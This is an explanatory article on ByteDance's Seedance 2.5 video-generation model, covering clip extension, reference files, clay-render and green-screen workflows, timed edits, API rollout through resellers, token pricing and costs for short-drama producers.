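Sources give different limits on video length. Volcano Engine's guide allows two extensions, according to rgb.ir, which would take a 30-second clip to 90 seconds. CapCut advertises a beta "Long Video Mode" for videos of up to 180 seconds. Runware tells users who want several minutes to use each new clip as the source for the next.

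Errors can build up in such a chain. Suppose the first clip shows a red coat and each extension copies it with a small error in colour, e. After n extensions, the coat differs from the original by

d = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If the errors are random, with a typical size s, some cancel out and the total after n extensions is about s√n. If they all go the same way, for example because the model makes every clip slightly warmer, the total is ns. A three-minute video made of 30-second clips needs five extensions, so it drifts by about 2.2 times s in the random case and 5 times s in the worse one. With 15-second clips, it would need 11 extensions and drift by about 3.3 or 11 times s. Longer clips therefore help even when the finished video is much longer than 30 seconds, as long as each extension is about as accurate as before.

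Mistakes can also become permanent. If the coat loses a button in the second clip and the user continues from there, the third clip will probably copy the coat without the button. The user can't always include the first clip as a reference too, because Cloudflare limits reference videos to 30 seconds in total, and a 30-second second clip would use all of that. Runway allows 30 seconds for each video, so both clips would fit. Users can also add a picture of the character to every request to give the model a consistent reference.

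Seedance 2.0 was weakest at extending videos in ByteDance's own test. ByteDance says version 2.5 keeps characters, settings and pacing consistent over several rounds of extension, but it has not published a new score.

### Skin, sound and stray subtitles

ByteDance also said it had made the picture look less artificial by working on skin, eyes, object texture, lighting and colour saturation. It reported "notable gains" in image, sound and motion, but gave no measurements for any of these changes in the launch post.

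When ByteDance announced Seedance 2.5 in June, The Next Web reported that the company claimed 20% better prompt adherence, the only number in circulation. It is unclear what the 20% refers to. In ByteDance's test, about 85% of Seedance 2.0's text-to-video clips followed the prompt well enough to be usable, and a 20% increase would take that share above 100%. The claim could mean that the average score rose by a fifth, from 3.43 to about 4.1 out of 5, which would be a large improvement. It could also mean that the share of failures fell by a fifth, from 15% to 12%, which most users would barely notice.

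Another claim was that unrequested subtitles and background music now appear less often. Films and online videos are full of both, so a model trained on them can easily add subtitles or music to a new clip. Unwanted music is hard to remove without damaging the speech, and it is a particular nuisance when joining several clips, because each may have a different tune. The problem has probably not gone away, since five of the six example prompts on Runway's help page include instructions to leave out music, and one of those also rules out subtitles and other on-screen text.

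Seedance 2.5 also supports more languages than Seedance 1.5 pro, which launched with six plus several Chinese dialects. 张 reports more than ten in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速*, and AdGreetz counts 11, including Portuguese, Japanese and Korean. Runware says a character can switch language within a clip. ByteDance published scores by language for the two previous models but not for this one, so it is unclear whether lip-sync is equally good in every language.

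Outside tests give some support to the claims about sound. *ORAV* (2026) ranks Seedance 2.5 above version 2.0 for both speech and music. At launch, ByteDance acknowledged that complicated movements can still break the laws of physics and that scenes in which many people or objects interact can still become unstable.

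## July 2026: reference files, clay renders, green screen and timed edits

In ByteDance's example of the singer, the prompt left her face, the corridor and the exact path of the camera to the model. That works if any singer will do, but a director who has already cast one needs more control. Seedance 2.5 offers this through more reference files, clay renders, green-screen footage, timestamps and edits to a finished clip. ByteDance has published no scores for any of these features, so most of the evidence comes from examples it chose itself and from user guides.

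### Fifty files and thirty seconds

Seedance 2.0 accepts up to 12 reference files in one request, according to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), although its separate limits for images, videos and audio add up to 15. Version 2.5 accepts 50:

| | Images | Videos | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most files in 2.0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Most files in 2.5 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Length in 2.5 | – | 2 to 30 seconds each, 30 in total | 2 to 30 seconds each, 30 in total |
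| Size of each file in 2.5 | Under 30 MB | Under 200 MB | Under 15 MB |
| File types in 2.5 | JPEG, PNG, WebP, BMP, TIFF, GIF, HEIC, HEIF | MP4, MOV | WAV, MP3 |

The file types and minimum lengths come from *Seedance 2.5*, documentation by the reseller EmpirioLabs. The Chinese outlet AIX Finance gives the same size limits and adds that images may not exceed 4K, while EmpirioLabs accepts up to 6,000 pixels a side.

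The limit on total length matters more than the number of files. Ten videos can total only 30 seconds, an average of three seconds each. *How To Use Seedance 2.5* (2026), a guide that BytePlus edited for the reseller fal, recommends five to ten seconds for a video that shows a subject, so only three to six fit. Runway mentions no combined limit, but BytePlus's 30-second figure is probably right because BytePlus sells the model for ByteDance.

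ByteDance may have set the limit to reduce computation. If it encodes reference files the same way as the clip, each 720p image adds one slice of 3,600 tokens. Thirty images would add 108,000 tokens to the 651,600 of a 30-second clip. Thirty seconds of reference video would add 651,600, doubling the clip's number of tokens and quadrupling the number of token pairs under full attention.

Adding more files can also make the model confuse them. BytePlus recommends images of no more than eight different subjects and warns that results may become less stable with nine to twelve. AIX Finance uploaded 30 images at once and found that the model still mixed up what some of them were for.

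According to Cloudflare, Seedance 2.5 accepts an audio file with no picture, so a user can start from a recorded line or a piece of music and have the model generate everything on screen.

### Giving each file a role

As in version 2.0, the prompt refers to each file by a label such as @Image 1. It should say what to take from the file and what to ignore. In BytePlus's example of a potter in a studio, one image sets the potter's face, hair and green apron, but not the background. Another sets the workbench, window and morning light, but not the people in the picture. A video sets the pace at which the hands shape the clay and lift the cup, but not the person, clothes or room. Without these exclusions, someone from the second image could appear in the clip.

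BytePlus also advises users to say when several images show the same object. If four images show a folding lamp from four sides, for example, users would write that all four show one lamp and that only one may appear. Otherwise, the model could treat them as four different lamps.

Cloudflare limits prompts, including these instructions, to 2,000 characters. BytePlus's example sentence for a single character, which names the image and limits its use to appearance, hair and clothes, is almost 90 characters long. About 22 files described this way would fill the prompt, leaving no room to describe the action. To use all 50 files on Cloudflare, users have to describe them in groups.

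### Eighteen images for a concert

ByteDance groups its files in this way in its main reference example, a 30-second classical concert:

| Images | What they set | What the model still has to invent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The concert hall | Parts of the hall outside the picture |
| 2 to 4 | The pianist, the cello and the violin | How the musicians move as they play |
| 5 | The lead singer | The voice, the gestures and the walk |
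| 6 to 10 | The rest of the orchestra | Who sits where |
| 11 to 14 | The choir | How the singers move together |
| 15 to 18 | The audience seating | How the audience reacts |

The text prompt describes the rest. It puts the orchestra at the sides and towards the rear, with the choir at the back of the stage. The clip opens with a wide view of the hall from above. The pianist begins, and the singer steps into the spotlight. The camera moves across the violin, the cello and the orchestra, and later the choir joins in. The singer makes eye contact with people in the front row, who smile and nod. Finally, the camera pulls back and the audience applauds.

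The prompt requires only the singer to match a reference image, Image 5, exactly. This makes sense because viewers are likely to see the singer's face up close and notice if it changes, but are much less likely to notice if two choir members swap places. For the orchestra and the choir, the prompt refers to a range of images. BytePlus's guide advises against this for characters who matter individually, because the model can't match each image to the right character.

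None of the 18 files is a recording, so the model has to generate the song, the voices and the playing. The prompt describes the sound only loosely, with a bright violin and a warm cello. The model also has to match the sound to the picture, so that the bow moves when the violin plays.

If each image of the orchestra and choir shows a different person or instrument, the model has to reproduce 13 of them, more than even the upper range in BytePlus's guide. The example is impressive if the clip follows every image, but ByteDance chose it and did not say how many attempts it took.

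### Copying a performance

Unlike a still image, a reference video can set camera movement, pace, framing, the path of each movement and the timing of speech, according to Runware's *Motion and performance transfer*. The model then rebuilds the picture around them. Runware's example combines a video of a dancer who reaches up, sweeps one arm down through a half-turn and folds into a crouch with an image of a cartoon fox in a green scarf. In the result, the fox performs the dance at the same pace and in the same framing.

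A fox that stands upright is fairly easy because it has two arms and two legs, like the dancer. A snake has no arms, so the model would have to substitute another movement when the dancer reaches up. Runware advises users to choose a character whose body resembles the original performer's.

Users can instead describe the dance in words. ByteDance compares the two methods in Dreamina's *How to Create an AI Dance Video From One Photo*. A text prompt leaves most of the poses, timing and rhythm to the model, whereas a dance video supplies them, so the model only has to transfer the movement to another body. A text prompt is enough if any lively dance will do, but a routine that viewers should recognise needs a video.

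The same method can translate a video. Runware turned one English cooking tip into Spanish, Japanese and French versions, each with a new face taken from an image. The new speakers lift a board of herbs at the same moment as the original cook. Each phrase also lasts as long as the English one, so a translator would have to write lines of the same length.

How closely Seedance 2.5 copies movement in general is unknown, and ByteDance has not released a score for it. Seedance 2.0 did not copy movement reliably. On its project page, ByteDance also promises "creative interpretation" of a video's intention and cinematic style. That might suit a user who wants to borrow a film's mood but not one who needs an exact dance step, so the prompt has to make clear which the user wants.

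### A rough scene in grey

A clay render is a reference video made in 3D software. An artist builds the scene from plain grey shapes, animates them and places a virtual camera. Leaving out colour and texture makes the scene much quicker to produce than a finished animation. Seedance uses the render for composition, poses, camera movement and the paths of people and objects. It takes the look from the prompt and other files. 字母AI's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng.com, compares the grey scene to a skeleton and the model's work to adding flesh and skin.

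张 reports that clay-render references are new in version 2.5, while ByteDance describes them as an improvement. Both could be right, because Seedance 2.0 could already copy movement from a video and users could upload a grey one, but ByteDance may have trained the new model specifically to treat grey shapes as placeholders.

BytePlus divides clay renders, which it calls blockouts, into two kinds:

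- A coarse blockout uses simple shapes to set movement and timing. In BytePlus's example, a tall cylinder stands for a museum guide and a rectangular block for a display cart. The prompt has to name what each shape represents, and images show the guide's uniform and the cart's clear cover. The model keeps the walking path, the camera's move towards the guide and the two cuts, but it has to invent how a person walks.
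- A fine blockout contains complete shapes, such as a sculpture with three rotating rings. The model keeps the structure and the movement and changes the materials, so that the rings become brass and the inner blades blue glass.

For coarse blockouts, BytePlus recommends adding arms or wings only if the artist has animated the whole action, because incomplete limbs can lead to stiff movement or a misread body. For fine blockouts, it tells users to remove the path lines, axes and camera outlines that 3D software displays, since these could appear in the clip.

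A clay render counts as a reference video, so a 30-second one uses up the whole video allowance. The user can still add 30 images and ten audio files.

### From grey parts to a finished car

ByteDance's car-assembly example needs only two files, a clay render and an image. The clay render sets the camera work, the composition, the order of assembly, and each part's shape, position and path. The image sets the materials, colours, lighting, reflections and atmosphere. The model combines them into a realistic film of a car being assembled.

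One image cannot show every side of a car, so the model still has to fill in the hidden surfaces. Reflections are harder, because polished paint reflects whatever surrounds it, and the reflections have to slide across a door as the door moves into place. A still image can only supply the style of these reflections.

Another of ByteDance's examples leaves even more to the model. A clay render sets the camera and the path of a flight through clouds, an ocean and outer space to a child's bedroom, where a father tucks in a blanket. One image sets the characters and the fairy-tale look throughout. The prompt has to list the scenes in order because the render's grey shapes don't show whether the child is flying past clouds or rocks.

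The shapes also help with light. A lamp can light only the surfaces that face it, and an object that blocks the light casts a shadow. On flat ground, the length of the shadow is

shadow length = height of the object / tan(angle of the light above the ground)

From a text prompt alone, the model has to generate both the layout and the light. A clay render already shows which way each surface faces and which objects are in front of others. According to ByteDance, the model uses this information to determine the shadows and the direction, colour and strength of the light. Shadow length depends on the light's angle, so a car 1.5 metres tall casts a 1.5-metre shadow when the light is 45 degrees above the horizon, but a shadow of about 4.1 metres when it is at 20 degrees.

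However, Seedance does not calculate light as 3D software does. Dreamina's *Turn GPT-6 Astra Blender Scenes into Videos with Seedance 2.5* explains that the model receives a rendered video rather than the 3D files, so it has to estimate depth and distance from the picture. ByteDance's statement that the lighting follows physical laws can therefore only mean that the lighting looks right. That is enough for an advertisement, but the clip is not a reliable way to check whether a headlamp dazzles oncoming drivers.

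Evidence from outside ByteDance for clay renders is limited but encouraging. Runware changed a grey armchair on a turntable into a leather one and reports that the result followed the original camera path. AIX Finance used a grey city and found that its buildings mostly stayed in place. Only ByteDance has shown the car assembly, which is a harder test because many parts move separately.

### A camera path in numbers and in words

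Words can describe a camera move only roughly. The singer's prompt, for example, asks the camera to arc around to the back of the stage, but doesn't give the camera's height, speed or distance from the singer. A full description would need three numbers for the camera's position and three for its direction in every frame. A 30-second clip at 24 frames a second has 720 frames, so it would need 4,320 numbers. A clay render contains all this information, so the user doesn't have to write it down.

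According to 字母AI, before clay renders, users who could not describe a camera move kept generating clips until one came out right. That takes time and money, especially at 30 seconds a clip. With a clay render, they can correct the camera in 3D software before paying for a generation.

Words are still better for simple shots and for people who don't use 3D software. BytePlus says the model understands common terms such as "orbit", "low angle" and "dolly zoom", and recommends describing the visible effect of rarer ones. For "rack focus", for example, a user would add that the leaves in front become blurred while the face behind them becomes sharp.

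Dreamina offers a plug-in called Clay Renderer for Blender, a free 3D program. The user renders the scene in Blender and clicks a button that uploads the video to Dreamina as a reference. The plug-in only saves the user from exporting and uploading the file by hand. Changes to the finished clip do not go back to Blender. If the director wants a table moved, the artist has to move it in Blender, render the scene again and generate a new clip.

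AIX Finance also reports a plug-in for Maya, a 3D program common in film studios. Dreamina's *Maya 3D Model to AI Video* describes only how to upload exported scenes, so the Maya plug-in is less certain. Both of Dreamina's pages quote satisfied users, but the quotes are dated January to mid-July, before Seedance 2.5 came out, so they are not evidence about the new model.

### One player, three settings

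In green-screen editing, the user uploads footage of a person in front of a plain backdrop, and the model replaces the backdrop with a new scene. In ByteDance's 15-second example, a football player moves past obstacles and training poles. The prompt divides the clip into three parts:

1. From 0 to 4 seconds, the player trains outdoors. The obstacles become rocks, bricks, tyres and wooden crates. Each new object has to stand where the old one stood, or the player will swerve around nothing and run through a crate.
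2. From 4 to 10 seconds, the player is in a locker room with friends who offer encouragement. The model has to generate the friends and make them look at the player and react at the right moments.
3. From 10 to 15 seconds, the player is in an international match and scores. The training poles become defenders, and a goalkeeper joins them. Poles stand still, but defenders have to lunge for the ball and still leave the player the same way through.

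The player's clothes change too, since the prompt asks for a new wardrobe. Mainly the person and the actions remain from the original footage.

Film-makers usually replace a green screen by keying. The software gives each pixel a value α, which is 1 where the pixel belongs to the subject and 0 where it belongs to the screen, with values in between at blurred edges and in fine hair. It then mixes the footage with a new background:

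new pixel = α × subject + (1 − α) × background

Keying leaves the subject as filmed. If the crew filmed the player in even light and still air, the player will look that way against any background. Artists have to adjust the colours and add shadows by hand, and they cannot easily make the player's shirt flap in the wind.

Seedance generates the subject and the background together, so it can change both. ByteDance names four things that should adapt to the new setting:

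- Clothes should blow in the same direction as everything else in the scene. If the trees on the training ground bend to the left, a shirt that hangs straight down looks wrong.
- Hair should respond to the same wind, and to rain if there is any.
- The player's gait should suit the ground. People run differently on loose stones than on a studio floor, and feet that don't react to the ground seem to float.
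- The light on the player should match the light in the scene. Sunlight comes from one side and casts a hard shadow, the lamps in a locker room shine from above, and the floodlights in a stadium can cast several faint shadows at once.

ByteDance also promises to keep the main subject intact, but a new gait changes the performance. That probably doesn't matter for a football montage, but an actor may have chosen a particular walk for a reason. Under BytePlus's stricter template for replacing a background, the model must keep the person's expression, position, size and movement, and change only what lies outside the person's outline.

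Runware's *Editing video* shows a simpler case, moving a presenter from a grey studio to a bright office. The backdrop does not have to be green, but a clean and evenly lit one gives better results. Runware asks in the prompt for slightly brighter light along the presenter's edges, because she would otherwise look pasted onto the office. Users therefore can't rely on the model to adapt the light without being told. The example keeps every movement unchanged, so only the football clip tests wind and gait.

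According to EmpirioLabs, the model rejects reference files that contain real faces. Green-screen footage usually shows a real person, so a studio may have to get its actors' faces approved before using it.

### What happens at which second

The football prompt also uses timestamp control, since it gives each setting its own time range. ByteDance's Peking opera example uses timestamps within a single continuous shot. During the first five seconds, the camera circles a warrior king called the Overlord. He spins, and the flags on his back sweep past the lens. While they block the view, the camera moves on to his companion, Consort Yu. From 6 to 10 seconds, it circles her as she swings her long sleeves. From 11 to 20 seconds, a second warrior enters with a flip and fights the Overlord, then all three strike a final pose.

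BytePlus describes three ways to write timing instructions. A range sets when an event starts and ends, such as from 3 to 7 seconds. A single time sets one key moment, such as a fast camera turn at 5 seconds. A relative time sets a delay after another event, such as the lights going out three seconds after someone presses a button.

None of these is exact. BytePlus compares a range to a budget and warns that an action may start a little before or after it. AIX Finance says the timing is accurate to within one second, and Dreamina advertises the same accuracy. That is usually good enough for a story, but music needs tighter timing. At 120 beats a minute, a cut that comes one second late is two beats late, and an editor would have to move it by hand.

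If Seedance 2.5 compresses video as version 1.0 did, each second consists of six slices, so the grid could represent intervals much shorter than a second. The compression is therefore probably less of an obstacle than getting the network to learn which words belong to which slices.

Users also have to fit the right amount of action into each time range. With too little, the model will add unrequested material to fill the time, and with too much it may cut too often or leave events out. For ordinary stories, BytePlus advises against timestamps and suggests describing how each stage ends. In its example, a florist finishes trimming the stems with the bouquet in her left hand and the scissors back on the right side of the bench. The next stage can then start from those positions, however long the first one took.

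### Changing part of a finished clip

Timestamps also work in edits. The user uploads a clip, names the seconds to change and describes the new content. In Runware's example, lightning flashes over a lighthouse between the second and fourth seconds, and the rest of the clip should stay the same. BytePlus's example changes the light on one wall from blue to orange between 4 and 7 seconds. Its prompt allows the person's skin colour to change with the light, since a face near an orange wall should look slightly orange.

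An edit can also apply to the whole clip. Runware removes a scooter from in front of a bakery and has the model fill the gap with cobblestones. The model has to generate that part of the street because the camera never recorded it. Runware also changes a grey afternoon in a café to dusk, then turns the same shot into a watercolour.

Users can edit the sound separately from the picture. BytePlus gives prompts that remove the music but keep the dialogue and other sounds, or that change a presenter's language but keep the speaking times. Removing the music should help users who get background music they did not ask for.

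A good edit prompt specifies what should stay the same as well as what should change. Runware warns that if a user writes only "make it warmer", the model may alter other things too. In Runway, users can instead show the change by drawing on a chosen frame, and Runway adds the drawing to the prompt as a timestamped image.

Seedance 2.0 could already edit a single character or action, although 字母AI writes that changing a red bottle to a blue one used to mean generating the whole video again. The clearer advance in version 2.5 is control over the timing of edits. ByteDance has not published a new editing score, so it is unknown whether version 2.5 is better at leaving the rest of the clip unchanged.

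The guides differ on how exact the edits are. Runware writes that its café edit "kept every pixel of the performance and the camera", which can't be literally true, because new lighting changes the colour of almost every pixel. BytePlus does not guarantee that an edited clip will match the original frame by frame. The clip may also be up to 0.3 seconds (about seven frames) longer or shorter, so the lips could be out of sync if an editor puts the original soundtrack under the new picture.

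An edited clip keeps the length and aspect ratio of its source, so the user cannot set either. BytePlus recommends sources under 20 seconds. It also recommends using ordinary editing software to finish any text that has to be correct, such as signs, formulas or product details.

### Moving the camera after the shot

A camera-only edit keeps the people, action and style but shows them from a different viewpoint. ByteDance's example is a 15-second breakfast scene with a new camera plan. For the first four seconds, the camera skims past a frying pan, follows a piece of toast as it pops up and whips round to the coffee. For the next three seconds, it moves along the rim of the pan while an egg flips and lands. It then rises to look straight down on the table and sinks over a plate and some keys. In the last four seconds, it follows a pair of hands, closes in on the breakfast and pulls back to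 show two people.

This edit changes the picture more than any other, because almost every pixel has to be new. If the original camera stood in front of the table, it did not record the top of the plate or the far side of the pan, so the model has to invent them and make them fit what the original does show. The model also has to add detail for the close-ups, where an egg that took up a small part of the original frame now fills it.

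The action should not change, so the egg also has to flip when it did in the original, and the camera has to be beside the pan at that moment. ByteDance presumably wrote the plan to fit the footage. A user who wants a close-up of the egg at ten seconds would have to change the action as well.

A new angle like this would save a film crew from reshooting the scene. It would be riskier for a product video, since the model might invent a back that doesn't match the real product. A reference image of the back would reduce that risk. The only example of such an elaborate camera edit comes from ByteDance, which has not published how often these edits succeed.

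### Swapping in something from a picture

Reference-based editing replaces part of a clip with something from another file. BytePlus's example swaps a yellow desk lamp for a white one. The original video determines the desk, the hands, the camera and the order of events, and an image determines only the look of the new lamp. The white lamp has to appear and disappear when the yellow one did, bend the same way and pass behind the same hand. The prompt also calls for exactly one white lamp, so that the model doesn't add a second or leave the yellow one in view.

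Runware points out that this is useful for a company that sells the same product in several colours. The company can film one advertisement and replace the product for each colour. The swap should work best when the two products have a similar shape. If the new lamp had no joint, the model would have to generate a different movement for the hand that bends the original.

An edit needs one source video, and users can add up to 30 images and ten audio files, according to EvoLink's *Seedance 2.5 Video Edit*. The source counts towards the limit of ten videos. BytePlus recommends only one to five images and warns that six to eight may make the result less stable. The 30-second limit on total video length also seems to include the source, so a user who edits a 30-second clip probably can't add a second video as a guide.

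Users who want several changes can make them one at a time, but each edit runs the clip through the model again and can introduce new errors. Runware recommends saving the clip as MOV rather than MP4 between edits because MOV preserves picture and sound better, though this doesn't prevent errors from the edits themselves.

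## August 2026: distribution, prices and first customers

On launch day, only users of ByteDance's own services could try these features. Companies that wanted Seedance 2.5 in their own software had to wait a week for the API, which cost about one and a half times as much as version 2.0's. That increase hardly matters to someone who makes a few clips for fun, but it matters to short-drama companies, which generate thousands and keep only some of them.

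### From Jimeng to the resellers

张 lists Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, among the first services to offer the model, along with Jimeng and Doubao Pro, the paid version of the Doubao chatbot.

The API opened later than the Chinese press had expected. On 9 July, 凤凰网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月16开放API* (2026) gave 16 July as the opening date, with access 48 hours earlier for customers who guaranteed 90 million yuan of spending. It also repeated a rumour, which proved wrong, that the price would be close to version 2.0's.

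Volcano Engine opened the API on 7 August. Six outside platforms offered the model that day, including LibTV and TapNow, two sites for making AI videos, according to 凤凰网's *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026). Bidnex's *First to Integrate Seedance 2.5!* (2026) says AlgoVideo, a tool for marketing videos, and AlgoMovie, a tool for comic dramas, were the first to integrate the model, but they offered it on the same day as the other platforms.

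It is less clear when customers outside China could use the API. *Seedance 2.5 Opens to Developers August 7, With EvoLink Access* (Jessie, 2026) reports that BytePlus also opened it on 7 August. Jessie is chief operating officer of EvoLink, a reseller that offered the model from the same day. In late August another reseller, CometAPI, still described broad access through BytePlus as unconfirmed. BytePlus may have let customers in gradually.

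| Date in 2026 | Where users could get Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Jimeng, Doubao Pro and Coze; CapCut announced its version |
| Early August | Dreamina, as promised at launch |
| 7 August | Volcano Engine and BytePlus APIs; LibTV, TapNow and four other Chinese platforms; EvoLink; AlgoVideo and AlgoMovie |
| During August | Cloudflare, AdGreetz, CometAPI and APIYI |
| By mid-September | Pika's platform for developers |
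| 23 October | The 4K version, for a few business customers |
| 16 November | The 4K API, for everyone |

### How a reseller passes on a request

Resellers do not run Seedance 2.5 themselves. The model is closed, and ByteDance does not let anyone download it, so every clip comes from ByteDance's computers whichever company sends the bill. A typical request goes through four steps:

1. The customer's software sends the reseller a prompt, a length, a resolution and any reference files.
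2. The reseller puts the request into ByteDance's format and forwards it under its own account.
3. The customer receives a task number straight away, while the model works on the clip. Hugging Face's *Seedance API*, a guide to the reseller Apiframe, gives a typical wait of about 300 seconds.
4. The customer's software keeps checking the task number until the clip is ready to download.

If a customer's software times out after two minutes and sends the request again, ByteDance may generate and charge for both clips. CometAPI therefore advises customers to look up the old task before starting a new one.

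Resellers can also leave features out. CometAPI documents only text-to-video and image-to-video, so its customers apparently can't use reference files. EvoLink lists text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video separately. Cloudflare offers most of the model's features, including editing and extension. Its customers, like AdGreetz's, can also supply the first and last frames and have the model fill in what happens between them. Cloudflare's form has a setting meant to hold the camera still, but it has no effect because ByteDance doesn't support it.

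Resolution also varied by reseller. In late August, APIYI sold 1080p clips, while CometAPI offered only 480p and 720p. ByteDance's launch post describes only the model, so anyone comparing services has to check which of its features each one offers.

Volcano Engine charges in yuan and BytePlus in dollars. BytePlus has a European data centre, but it handles only chat and images, so requests for Seedance video have to go to the Asia-Pacific region, according to TanStack's programming guide *BytePlus*. A European company with strict rules about where its footage may go could find this a bigger obstacle than the price. American users can reach the model through companies such as Runway, even though CapCut left the United States off its list.

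### What a token costs

ByteDance charges by the token, and the number of tokens depends on the size and length of the clip:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds / 1,024

At 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second, each second of video is billed as 21,600 tokens. The divisor, 1,024, is probably deliberate. It equals 16 × 16 × 4, so one billing token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, the same patch that one token represents inside Seedance 1.0. This is some evidence that Seedance 2.5 still compresses video this way, but ByteDance may just have kept an old formula so that customers can compare bills.

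In China, Seedance 2.5 costs 70 yuan per million tokens, or 42 yuan if the request includes a video, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026). Version 2.0 cost 46 and 28 yuan. The price of a second of 720p video therefore rose from about 1 yuan to 1.5. BytePlus charges $10.70 and $6.40 per million tokens, as CometAPI reports, which is slightly more than the Chinese prices.

These rates cover 480p and 720p. For 1080p, Artificial Analysis listed $34.12 per minute in late October, which works out at $11.70 per million tokens. Without a reference video, clips cost:

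| Resolution | Tokens per second | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | about 9,600 | $0.51 | $3.08 |
| 720p | 21,600 | $1.16 | $6.93 |
| 1080p | 48,600 | $2.84 | $17.06 |

Volcano Engine charged about 1 yuan, or $0.15, per second for Seedance 2.0, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026). Seedance 2.5 may look cheap next to the $0.30 per second of 720p that *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gave for Seedance 2.0 in April, but that seems to have been the price at outside services such as Higgsfield.

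Seedance 2.5 was the most expensive model on the October board. A minute of 1080p video cost $24.00 with Veo 3.1, $22.45 with Seedance 2.0 and $12.00 with Wan 3.0. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 cost $9.12 a minute, little more than a quarter of Seedance 2.5's price, and voters rated its clips about as highly as Seedance 2.5's.

### Reference videos and edits

Reference images add nothing to the bill, so the concert with 18 images costs the same as a clip from text alone. Reference videos are different. They bring the lower rate, but ByteDance adds their length to the length of the clip:

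cost = lower rate × tokens per second × (seconds of reference video + seconds of new clip)

CometAPI reports that BytePlus's example prices for a five-second clip at 720p range from $1.244 to $4.838. The higher price corresponds to 35 seconds, which is the five-second clip plus the maximum 30 seconds of reference video. The lower price corresponds to nine seconds. The shortest permitted reference video is two seconds, which would bring the total to only seven, so some customers must be paying for more video than they use. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared* confirms that ByteDance sets minimum charges. Without a minimum, a clip with a two-second reference video would be cheaper than a clip with none.

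Editing a clip therefore costs more than generating a new one from text. The edited clip is as long as the original, so editing a 30-second clip costs as much as 60 seconds at the lower rate, or $8.29 at 720p, compared with $6.93 for a new clip. An edit is still worth the money if everything else in the clip is right, but a user who dislikes several things should probably start again.

An extension costs the same as an edit of the same length. A 90-second video made from one clip and two 30-second extensions costs about $23.50 at 720p, if each extension uses only the previous clip as its reference and every generation works on the first attempt.

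### What resellers add

CometAPI charges the same as BytePlus. The American video company Pika charges 5% more in its price list, *Seedance 2.5*, as does Segmind in *Seedance 2.5 Pricing*. In return, their customers get one account and one bill for models from many companies.

APIYI at first charged $0.90 for five seconds of video at 720p, less than ByteDance's own international price. It then raised the price to $1.35 because ByteDance charges about 1.5 times as much per token for version 2.5 as for 2.0, according to APIYI (2026). Pika took 24% off 1080p until 16 September in a promotion with BytePlus, which made a 1080p token cheaper than a 720p one. A 30-second clip at 1080p cost $13.65 during the promotion.

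### The cost of a usable clip

BytePlus and Pika charge only for successful generations, but "successful" means that the system returned a video. The customer still pays if the singer has six fingers. A more useful figure is the price of a clip divided by the share of clips that someone can use:

cost per usable clip = price per attempt / share of usable clips

If one attempt in three is good enough, a usable 30-second clip costs on average about $51 at 1080p and $21 at 720p. A budget also has to allow for bad luck. The chance that five attempts in a row fail is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, so roughly one clip in eight would cost more than $85 at 1080p.

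The one-in-three success rate is an assumption. ByteDance has not published a rate for Seedance 2.5, and it depends on how demanding the user is. *Hell Grind*, a feature-length AI film, used 253 shots in its first 22 minutes, chosen from more than 16,000 generated clips, TMTPost reported in August. At Seedance 2.5's price for five seconds at 720p, the roughly 63 clips generated per shot would have cost about $73. About 98% of the clips went unused, but many of them may have been good alternatives rather than failures.

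Long clips make failures more expensive. If a face goes wrong in the 28th second, the user has paid for all 30. In a simplified case where a clip consists of three ten-second parts that fail independently, and one full clip in three is usable, each part must succeed about 69% of the time, because 0.69³ is about 0.33. Someone who made the three parts separately at 1080p and repeated only the failed ones would spend about $25 instead of $51. The separate parts might not match, though, and repairing them would use up the saving. The longer clip is probably still the better choice for a single shot with no cuts, such as the singer's walk to the stage, but separate clips may well be cheaper for a scene with cuts.

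Another way to save money is to test a prompt at 480p and pay for 1080p only once it works. Three drafts and one final version would cost about $26. But the final version is a new clip, not a sharper copy of the draft. Cloudflare lets users fix the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, but warns that the same seed may not give the same result. Cao Yun, who works at an animation company in Hangzhou, told TMTPost that the same prompt can produce a noticeably different clip at a higher resolution in both version 2.0 and version 2.5. The 4K version's draft mode is meant to solve this.

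### No Fast or Mini version

ByteDance sold cheaper versions of Seedance 2.0 within months of its release, but by early December it was not known to have done the same for 2.5. When the new API opened on 7 August, ByteDance discounted Seedance 2.0 Fast and Mini for a month. Mini fell to about 0.2 yuan per second of 720p video, less than a seventh of the price of Seedance 2.5. ByteDance evidently expected many customers to stay with the older models.

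The only later variant, Seedance 2.5 4K, is a higher-end version. It has 10-bit colour and is better at preserving the sharpness and colours of uploaded footage, according to 凤凰网科技. Customers quoted by Volcano Engine also praised how it imitates camera lenses, such as the gradual blur behind an actor in a close-up. Volcano Engine chose which customers to quote, so their praise is weak evidence of how the model performs for everyone else.

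### Short dramas

Short dramas are series made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. In April, according to CnTechPost, Volcano Engine said that film and short-drama producers using Seedance 2.0 had cut their costs by 70% to 90% compared with traditional methods. This is weak evidence, because Volcano Engine sells the model and was passing on its customers' best figures, but a large saving is plausible because these producers no longer need actors, sets or a camera crew. It is less clear whether Seedance 2.5 is worth paying for when version 2.0 already provides most of that saving.

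For a small company in Zhengzhou, the answer is "sometimes". An employee whom TMTPost calls Xiao Yu says that the company makes AI comic dramas as a subcontractor several layers down and earns about 500 yuan per finished minute. Clients expect the quality that used to come with a budget of 1,000 yuan or more. At Volcano Engine's prices for 720p, and again assuming that one clip in three is usable, the costs compare as follows:

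| One finished minute | Cost of generation | Share of the 500-yuan fee |
|---|---|---|
| All Seedance 2.0 | 179 yuan | 36% |
| 10 seconds of 2.5, the rest 2.0 | 194 yuan | 39% |
| All Seedance 2.5 | 272 yuan | 54% |

The company has to pay for wages, editing and everything else out of what remains. At 1080p, a minute made entirely with Seedance 2.5 would cost roughly 700 yuan, more than the company earns.

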